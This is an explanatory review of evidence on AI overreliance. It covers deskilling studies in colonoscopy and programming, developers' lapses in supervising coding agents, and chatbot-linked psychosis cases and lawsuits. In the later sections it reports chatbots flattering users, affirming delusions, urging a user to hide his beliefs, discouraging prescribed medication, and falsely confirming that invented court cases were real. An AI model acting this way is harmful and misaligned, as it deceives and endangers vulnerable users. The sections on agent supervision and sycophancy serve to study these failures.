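In some workplaces, staff use AI on some days and not on others, or practise with it and later have to work without it. Records from these workplaces can show how well people work without AI, which logs of their conversations with an assistant can't. Elsewhere, researchers mostly have to ask people how AI has affected them.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

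During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and it is a standard measure of how well a doctor searches. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage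 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study didn't randomise patients between the two periods, and other things changed besides the AI. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients in the second period were slightly younger and more often men. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why 37% of the patients had come. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that the extra work could have left doctors tired or short of time. A record of how long the doctors spent looking would have helped to test this, but the researchers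 didn't have one.

The results from the days with AI also raise doubts. Doctors using the system found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, fewer than before it was introduced, although after adjustment this difference could be due to chance. Such systems usually raise detection in trials, so something else may have lowered the rate on all days, such as patients having fewer adenomas. Or doctors may have begun to look less carefully, whether the AI was on or off. Budzyń and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, and add that trials may exaggerate the benefits of AI if they compare it with doctors who already depend on it.

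The drop was also very uneven. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, though the men's fall could be chance. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, but unusually high rates tend to move back towards the average anyway.

Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had 27.6 years of experience on average, and Osmani doubted that they could lose a skill in three months. They may instead have got used to waiting for the marker to appear. The effect on patients would be the same, but a habit may be easier to reverse. In a letter published under the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may move their attention to other parts of the examination when a tool reliably handles one part. They want hospitals to measure performance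 separately with and without AI, and to schedule regular work with the system off. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

Later studies have not found the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. It counted examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres, so its rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

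| Examinations that found a growth | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced Norwegian doctors while they had it. Once it was gone, neither they nor the experienced doctors differed significantly from where they had started. For the experienced doctors, the uncertainty range is roughly 23% to 31%, so a lasting fall of six points is unlikely, but a fall of two or three points is possible. The evidence on the inexperienced doctors is weaker because three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and because all seven were still learning, which could have hidden a loss.

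Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided work got worse, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The effect might therefore exist but fade once doctors stop using AI. Okumura and colleagues provide some evidence against this in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025). Their hospital put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, so there too AI was in use alongside unaided work. Across 4,712 matched examinations by 53 doctors, detection without AI didn't decline, and doctors who had started with high rates continued to improve. Doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, so this study doesn't rule out a small effect either. Together, the three studies make a large, general loss of skill from these systems look doubtful.

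### Programmers who practise with AI and compete without it

Unlike colonoscopy systems, which do one narrow task, a language model can do nearly all of a programmer's practice. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Anyone can use the site to solve programming problems and enter rated contests. Users may practise with AI, and the site has banned it in contests since September 2024 but doesn't enforce the ban. Yao matched 2,480 of the users to the entry lists of two elite competitions, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) and the International Olympiad in Informatics, which supervise their finalists and don't let them use AI.

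Codeforces doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao inferred it from how people practised. Someone who pastes in an AI's solution should solve more problems on the first attempt, need fewer attempts overall and make fewer quick corrections after a failure. Yao combined these three signs into one score.

Among users who weren't on the elite lists, those with a score one standard deviation higher after ChatGPT's release gained about 18 fewer rating points, when the average gain was 300. Among users on the lists, the difference was about four points and could easily have been zero. At the ICPC finals, by contrast, among contestants who had begun competing after AI coding tools appeared, those whose practice had moved further towards the AI-like pattern were on teams that solved slightly more problems. That result comes from only 67 people and narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance, but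 it differs significantly from the result for contestants who began earlier.

The way contestants reach the finals could by itself make AI look good for talented people and bad for everyone else. Suppose practising with AI lets half of all programmers solve one more problem unaided and the other half one fewer, so that its average effect is zero. If the qualifying rounds ban AI and admit only the first half, every finalist who practised with AI will have gained from it. Yao offers a similar explanation: people who let AI replace their practice fail to qualify, and those who use it to practise harder get through. But finalists also tend to have coaches and strong teammates, and Yao can't separate the effect of these from that of the qualifying rounds. We therefore can't tell from the finals how practising with AI affects an ordinary learner.

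There are also reasons to doubt the result for ordinary users. Their practice was already changing before ChatGPT, with no clear break when it arrived. The difference between newer and older users was largest on fairly hard problems and absent on the easiest ones, where an AI would have been most likely to get the answer right first time. If AI were holding users back, those whose practice moved most towards the AI-like pattern should have gained less than others, but they did not. More of the elite users than of the others were also excluded from the analysis because they had stopped practising, and when Yao relaxed that filter, elite users with high scores made smaller gains too. The randomised trials of pupils and programmers are better evidence that handing over practice to AI can impair learning. Yao's results are a reason to be careful when drawing conclusions from any group selected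 by a test.

### Skills that had gone, and skills that stayed

The clearest workplace case of deskilling involves an automated accounting system rather than modern AI. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had used the system for more than a decade. When they lost it, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Bainbridge had predicted this kind of skill loss for plant operators, and among the accountants it took years rather than months.

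Yao also cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found the opposite at a call centre, where staff used an AI assistant that suggested replies. When the assistant broke down, those who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before it was introduced, so they seem to have learned from its suggestions. The accountants' system did the work for them, while the call centre staff read each suggestion and decided whether to use it. That difference may explain the results, but two workplaces are too few to be sure.

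### Supervising AI agents

Many programmers now spend less time writing code and more time supervising agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it edits a file or runs a command, or go ahead without asking. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that new users let it go ahead without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

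Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so growing complacency may not explain the change. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's analysis, reports that new users interrupted in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. People seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. Part of the change may have occurred because Claude Code asked for approval by default and people take time to find the setting that changes this. Neither rate shows whether users interrupted at the right moments.

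Approving each step may provide little supervision. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission requests and suggests that approval can become a habit. Anthropic was explaining why it had switched to a default with fewer requests, so it had a reason to stress this. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, and the figure, like other agreement rates, doesn't show how often users approved bad ones.

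Developers' own accounts suggest that their attention to AI agents slips. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 42.1% of developers surveyed said they sometimes skip or cut short their review of an agent's reasoning because they lack time, are tired or have too much information to read, and 25.2% described their attention as limited or declining. One participant felt that following an agent too closely defeats the purpose of having one. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that only 20% of developers kept or checked a log of what their agents had done. Most found supervising agents demanding even when their overall workload had gone down.

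The amount of code makes close reading harder still. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. At 20 seconds a line, 10,000 lines would take about 55 hours to read. So developers supervise in other ways, such as approving a plan beforehand and testing the result. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers working out such methods as they go along. These methods can be sensible, but a test only catches the faults that someone thought to test for. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 users of coding agents, nearly all with at least eight years' programming experience. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs getting through review, and 12 about losing their understanding of their own code. Developers who lose that understanding will be less able to notice when an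 agent goes wrong.

### What workers say about their own thinking

Lenharo reports a 2026 survey of American health-care workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried that over-reliance on AI would lead to a loss of skills. The survey is a good measure of concern among clinicians, who may have seen colleagues become careless. Their concern may also reflect the news, since the Polish study had received wide coverage the year before.

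Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used AI at least weekly and collected 936 examples of tasks they had done with it. People reported less critical thinking when they were more confident that the AI could do a task, and more when they were more confident in their own ability.

This fits the theory that trust leads people to check less. But the survey measured how much thinking people remembered doing on a task, and someone can skip the thinking without losing the ability to do it. Skipping it may also be sensible, for instance when asking an AI to put a list in alphabetical order.

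Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, surveyed 666 people in the UK and found that those who used AI tools more scored lower on critical thinking, with a correlation of −0.68. They also did more cognitive offloading, which Gerlich proposes as the reason for the lower scores. The correlation is very large for this kind of research, where many things influence thinking. Some of it may come from the way people answer questionnaires, since the study relied heavily on their descriptions of their own habits. For example, someone who sees herself as independent-minded may say both that she thinks hard and that she seldom uses AI.

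Neither survey can show a decline, because each questioned people only once. If people who dislike demanding thinking use AI more, heavy users would score lower even if AI had no effect. Age, education and type of work could also affect both AI use and scores.

### When developers misjudged their own speed

Asking people whether AI has changed them doesn't get around this, because they can be wrong about their own work. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, documented this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but they had actually taken 19% longer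 with AI.

The slowdown is now out of date. In February 2026 METR published early results from a second trial with newer tools. Developers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though both uncertainty ranges included no change. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI even for pay, and others left out the tasks they most wanted its help with. The trial therefore missed much of the work where AI would have saved the most time. Agents have improved a great deal since those results were published.

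The misjudgement hasn't gone out of date in the same way. Experts judged work they had just finished and got the direction of the effect wrong. Skill is harder to judge than speed, because it changes slowly and people rarely test it. The Turkish pupils who learned less after practising with a chatbot didn't notice either. Bastos and Ribeiro (2026), in *Verification-Conditioned Use*, interviewed 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil. The interviewees tended to say that AI made them feel more capable and to deny that they themselves depended on it. They may have been right, since most said they used AI only where they could check the result, but an interview can't settle whether they were. For the same reason, the clinicians' fears could be too high or too low.

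### Distrusting AI and using it anyway

Surveys of public trust can show whether people who distrust AI avoid using it. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that 66% used AI regularly but 46% were willing to trust it. At least 20% of respondents therefore used AI regularly without being willing to trust it.

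People can use AI without relying on its answers, but about two thirds of the employees who used it at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and more than half said it had led them to make mistakes. The survey asked about trust in AI systems in general, so respondents may have been thinking of anything from facial recognition to automated hiring. Someone can be wary of those systems and still accept a chatbot's summary of a meeting. In Lee and See's terms, general distrust isn't specific enough to protect people when a particular answer is wrong.

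Programmers show the same split between use and trust with tools they know well. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of developers, 84% used AI tools or planned to, while 46% distrusted the accuracy of the tools' output and 33% trusted it. Using a tool they distrust can be reasonable for programmers, because they can run the code to see whether it works. Office workers may also send colleagues drafts they doubt, but they have no such test for a message.

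## Case reports, lawsuits and incidents

Psychosis and suicide are too serious for researchers to risk in an experiment and too rare to show up in most surveys. Most of the evidence linking them to chatbots comes from individual cases that doctors, lawyers or companies have described.

A single case can show that a harm is possible and how it happened, and can prompt better studies. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis. Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* describes his plan to test the idea, starting with case reports.

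A single case can't show how common a harm is, because nobody knows how many similar users came to no harm. It also rarely shows whether the chatbot caused the harm. Suppose that 25 in every 100,000 people develop psychosis for the first time each year. Among 800 million chatbot users, about 200,000 would do so even if chatbots had no effect on anyone, and some of them would be having long conversations with one at the time.

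*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) mentions a patient who became psychotic after taking sodium bromide at a chatbot's suggestion. Doctors already understand how bromide causes psychosis. Cases that involve only conversation are much harder to interpret, because conversation is not a known cause of psychosis.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. VentureBeat (2025) reported that ChatGPT began praising almost any idea users had, and that users saw it support delusions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), ChatGPT also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse.

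The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This fits other evidence that training on approval can produce flattery. However, OpenAI's assessment was an early one, and because the changes arrived together, the incident doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

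OpenAI's automated test results had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. That trial was unlikely to catch sycophancy, because it relied on signs of approval, which flattery tends to win. No test in the release process specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' response and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

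OpenAI could see by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then started adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block future releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even if users seemed happy. OpenAI also said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

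Developers have rarely explained an incident of this kind so fully, but OpenAI didn't estimate how many people the update had harmed. The faulty version was in use for only about four days, so it can't explain conversations that went wrong over several months. Its replacement was also a version of GPT-4o, the model involved in many of the later case reports and lawsuits.

### Delusions that grew in conversation

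Pierre and colleagues' patient was a 26-year-old medical professional who had never been psychotic. After 36 hours without sleep, she began asking GPT-4o whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. The chatbot warned her that it could never replace him, but it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and later, "You're not crazy." Within hours she was in hospital, believing she could communicate with her dead brother. She recovered with antipsychotic medication.

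Three months later she became ill again. By then she had stopped the antipsychotic, resumed a prescribed stimulant and lost sleep while travelling. She was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and this time her delusions developed largely without the chatbot's encouragement. The second episode suggests that she might have fallen ill the first time even without ChatGPT. In the logs from the first episode, however, ChatGPT helped to build her belief that she could reach her brother.

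*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who became manic after taking several drugs. He had slept about five hours in six nights. GPT-4o gave him some sensible advice, such as to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan, but also told him he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment". Shah and Morrin consider the drugs a more likely cause than the chatbot.

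There is better evidence that the chatbot interfered with his treatment, which can do harm even when a chatbot didn't start the illness. The chatbot discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic that doctors had prescribed in the emergency department, and when he refused the drug there, he said a chatbot's advice had influenced him.

Other causes are harder to find for the illness of a Danish student in his twenties, who had no personal or family history of mental illness and used no drugs. He uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. Over the following weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT repeatedly affirmed these beliefs and urged him not to tell people who wouldn't understand. Seven months after leaving hospital he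 was well and had a full-time job.

He was also finishing his thesis while both his parents were seriously ill, and a first episode of mania often comes at about his age, so he might have become ill anyway. He mentioned ChatGPT when he arrived at hospital, but the staff didn't ask more about it. Its role became clear only months later, when he read a newspaper article about similar cases and contacted the journalist.

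### Cause, amplifier or subject matter

"AI psychosis" is a media label for several different situations, not a diagnosis. The psychiatrist John Torous and two co-authors sort these situations by the chatbot's role, as Torous explains in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026). Bergson, Vassall and colleagues classified patients at an American medical centre by these roles in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026). They searched the notes of 215,712 people receiving mental health care and found 28, or 0.013%, whose chatbot use appeared to have made their psychosis worse.

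| Role of the chatbot | What it means | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifier | It worsens symptoms that the person already has | 18 |
| Object | The delusion is about the chatbot or AI | 6 |
| Catalyst | It sets off symptoms in someone who was previously healthy | 3 |
| Co-author | It develops a harmful story together with the user | 0 |
| None of these | | 1 |

These judgements were based on doctors' notes, without the chat logs, and nobody has validated the categories. Seventeen of the 28 patients were having their first psychotic episode, a larger share than among patients who used chatbots harmlessly. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. But doctors may ask new patients more about their recent lives, and so hear about chatbots more often.

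Østergaard's group did a similar search in Denmark. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that among nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, 38 seemed to have come to harm from using a chatbot, most often through worsening delusions. That rate, about 0.07%, isn't comparable with the American one because it includes problems such as eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The Danish notes also described 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms.

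Østergaard calls the Danish cases the tip of the iceberg. Torous expected a wave of patients after reading the news but never saw one, and thinks chatbots very rarely act as a catalyst for illness. Their disagreement depends partly on how often doctors would notice a chatbot's part in an illness. The Danish student's doctors missed it even though he had told them about ChatGPT, so the fact that a clinic sees few such cases is only weak evidence that they are rare.

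The order of events can rule out some explanations. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages before he began spending most evenings with a chatbot. The chatbot can't have started those beliefs, though it may have made them harder to treat. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports the opposite order in a 13-year-old girl. Her parents found thousands of messages from the three months before she went to hospital, including replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. But she also had a fever and fluctuating confusion, which can point to a physical illness.

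Chatbots probably worsen some people's delusions. In the logs of these patients, as in those that Moore and colleagues collected, the chatbot agrees with delusions and adds to them. People have long had delusions about radio and television too, but a television can't answer them, and nobody concludes that it causes psychosis. If a chatbot is only the subject of a delusion, taking it away won't stop the illness. The evidence that chatbots cause psychosis in healthy people is much weaker, because it rests on a handful of patients who might have become ill anyway. Bergson and colleagues want studies that follow patients over time and include their chat logs.

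### Lawsuits over deaths and self-harm

Lawsuits can reveal chat logs and company documents that researchers never see, but they begin with one side's account. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI. According to Fortune (2025), they allege that the company's systems detected how serious his conversations had become but did not end them. Seven more suits followed in November, four of them over suicides. The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

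The estate of Suzanne Adams claims that ChatGPT intensified her son's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her before he killed her and himself, according to Fortune (2025). Two other suits are about misplaced trust in ChatGPT's medical advice. Parents allege that it designed a schedule for their daughter to reduce the medication that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A pastor says that its advice led him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

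OpenAI denies responsibility. Replying to the Raine suit in November 2025, it said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. This doesn't directly answer the family's complaint, since a chatbot can recommend help many times and still respond dangerously in between. In a case about a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

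The main rulings so far concern whether and where cases can proceed. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026, including the Raines'. Coordination lets one judge handle the questions the cases share, but it doesn't decide who is right. In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit over the deaths of Adams and her son. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that OpenAI had argued that a state case already covered the claims, but the judge found that the state case wouldn't resolve all of them. The families' cases in San Francisco were still open on 1 December 2026, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) appeared.

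In the best-known case against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead and treated the chatbot as a product (*In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*, 2025). At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so the ruling did not establish that the chatbot had caused Setzer's death. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so her case ended without a trial on that question.

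Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states' main charge is that the company made unfounded claims about safety. The states also cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users and fostered dependence. They might win a claim about misleading advertising without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death, so a victory might not settle the medical question of causation.

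### Laws on companion chatbots

California passed SB 243 in October 2025, after Garcia had campaigned for it, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, and excludes those that only handle tasks such as customer service. Companies that run companion chatbots must:

- tell users that they are talking to an AI, if a reasonable person might think it was human
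- follow and publish a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and refer users at risk to crisis services
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human
- take reasonable steps to keep it from showing those minors sexually explicit images
- report each year, from July 2027, how often they have referred users to crisis services.

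People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A New York law, in force since November 2025, also requires regular reminders that the chatbot isn't human and a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

The crisis procedures address the most dangerous moments in a conversation. The reminders that a chatbot is a machine may help less, because people who become attached to one usually know this already. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, telling people that a reply came from an AI didn't reduce the effect of its flattery. Neither law limits flattery. California's annual reports will make the number of referrals public, but not the number of people harmed.

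### Invented citations in court

Overreliance is much easier to establish when a lawyer cites an invented case, because anyone can check whether the case exists. The brief with six invented cases that Ibrahim and colleagues mention was filed in *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's suit over an alleged knee injury. The passenger's lawyer had used ChatGPT for research, and when he asked it whether the cases were real, it answered that they were.

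In June 2023 the judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He faulted the lawyers mainly for standing by the invented cases after the airline and the court questioned them. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool for help.

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It had passed 500 entries by November 2025 and shows that people kept filing such material long after *Mata* had made the mistake famous. The entries can't be used to estimate how likely a lawyer is to make the mistake, because many of the filings came from people without a lawyer, the database leaves out inventions that nobody noticed, and nobody knows how many filings used AI without such an error.

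### The strike on a school in Minab

The most serious allegation of overreliance by professionals concerns the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The US military was using Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, which helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

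If the target list still showed the school as a military building, officers working without AI could have made the same mistake. If the system flagged a doubt and someone overrode it, that person relied on the system too little. If officers had evidence that the building was a school and followed the system's suggestion anyway, that would be automation bias.

Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. As with coding agents, a person's approval doesn't rule out overreliance. The rate of a thousand targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school, because many officers may have worked at once. To judge whether the officers relied too much on AI, investigators would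 need to know what the system recommended, what the officers knew and what they had time to check. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026.
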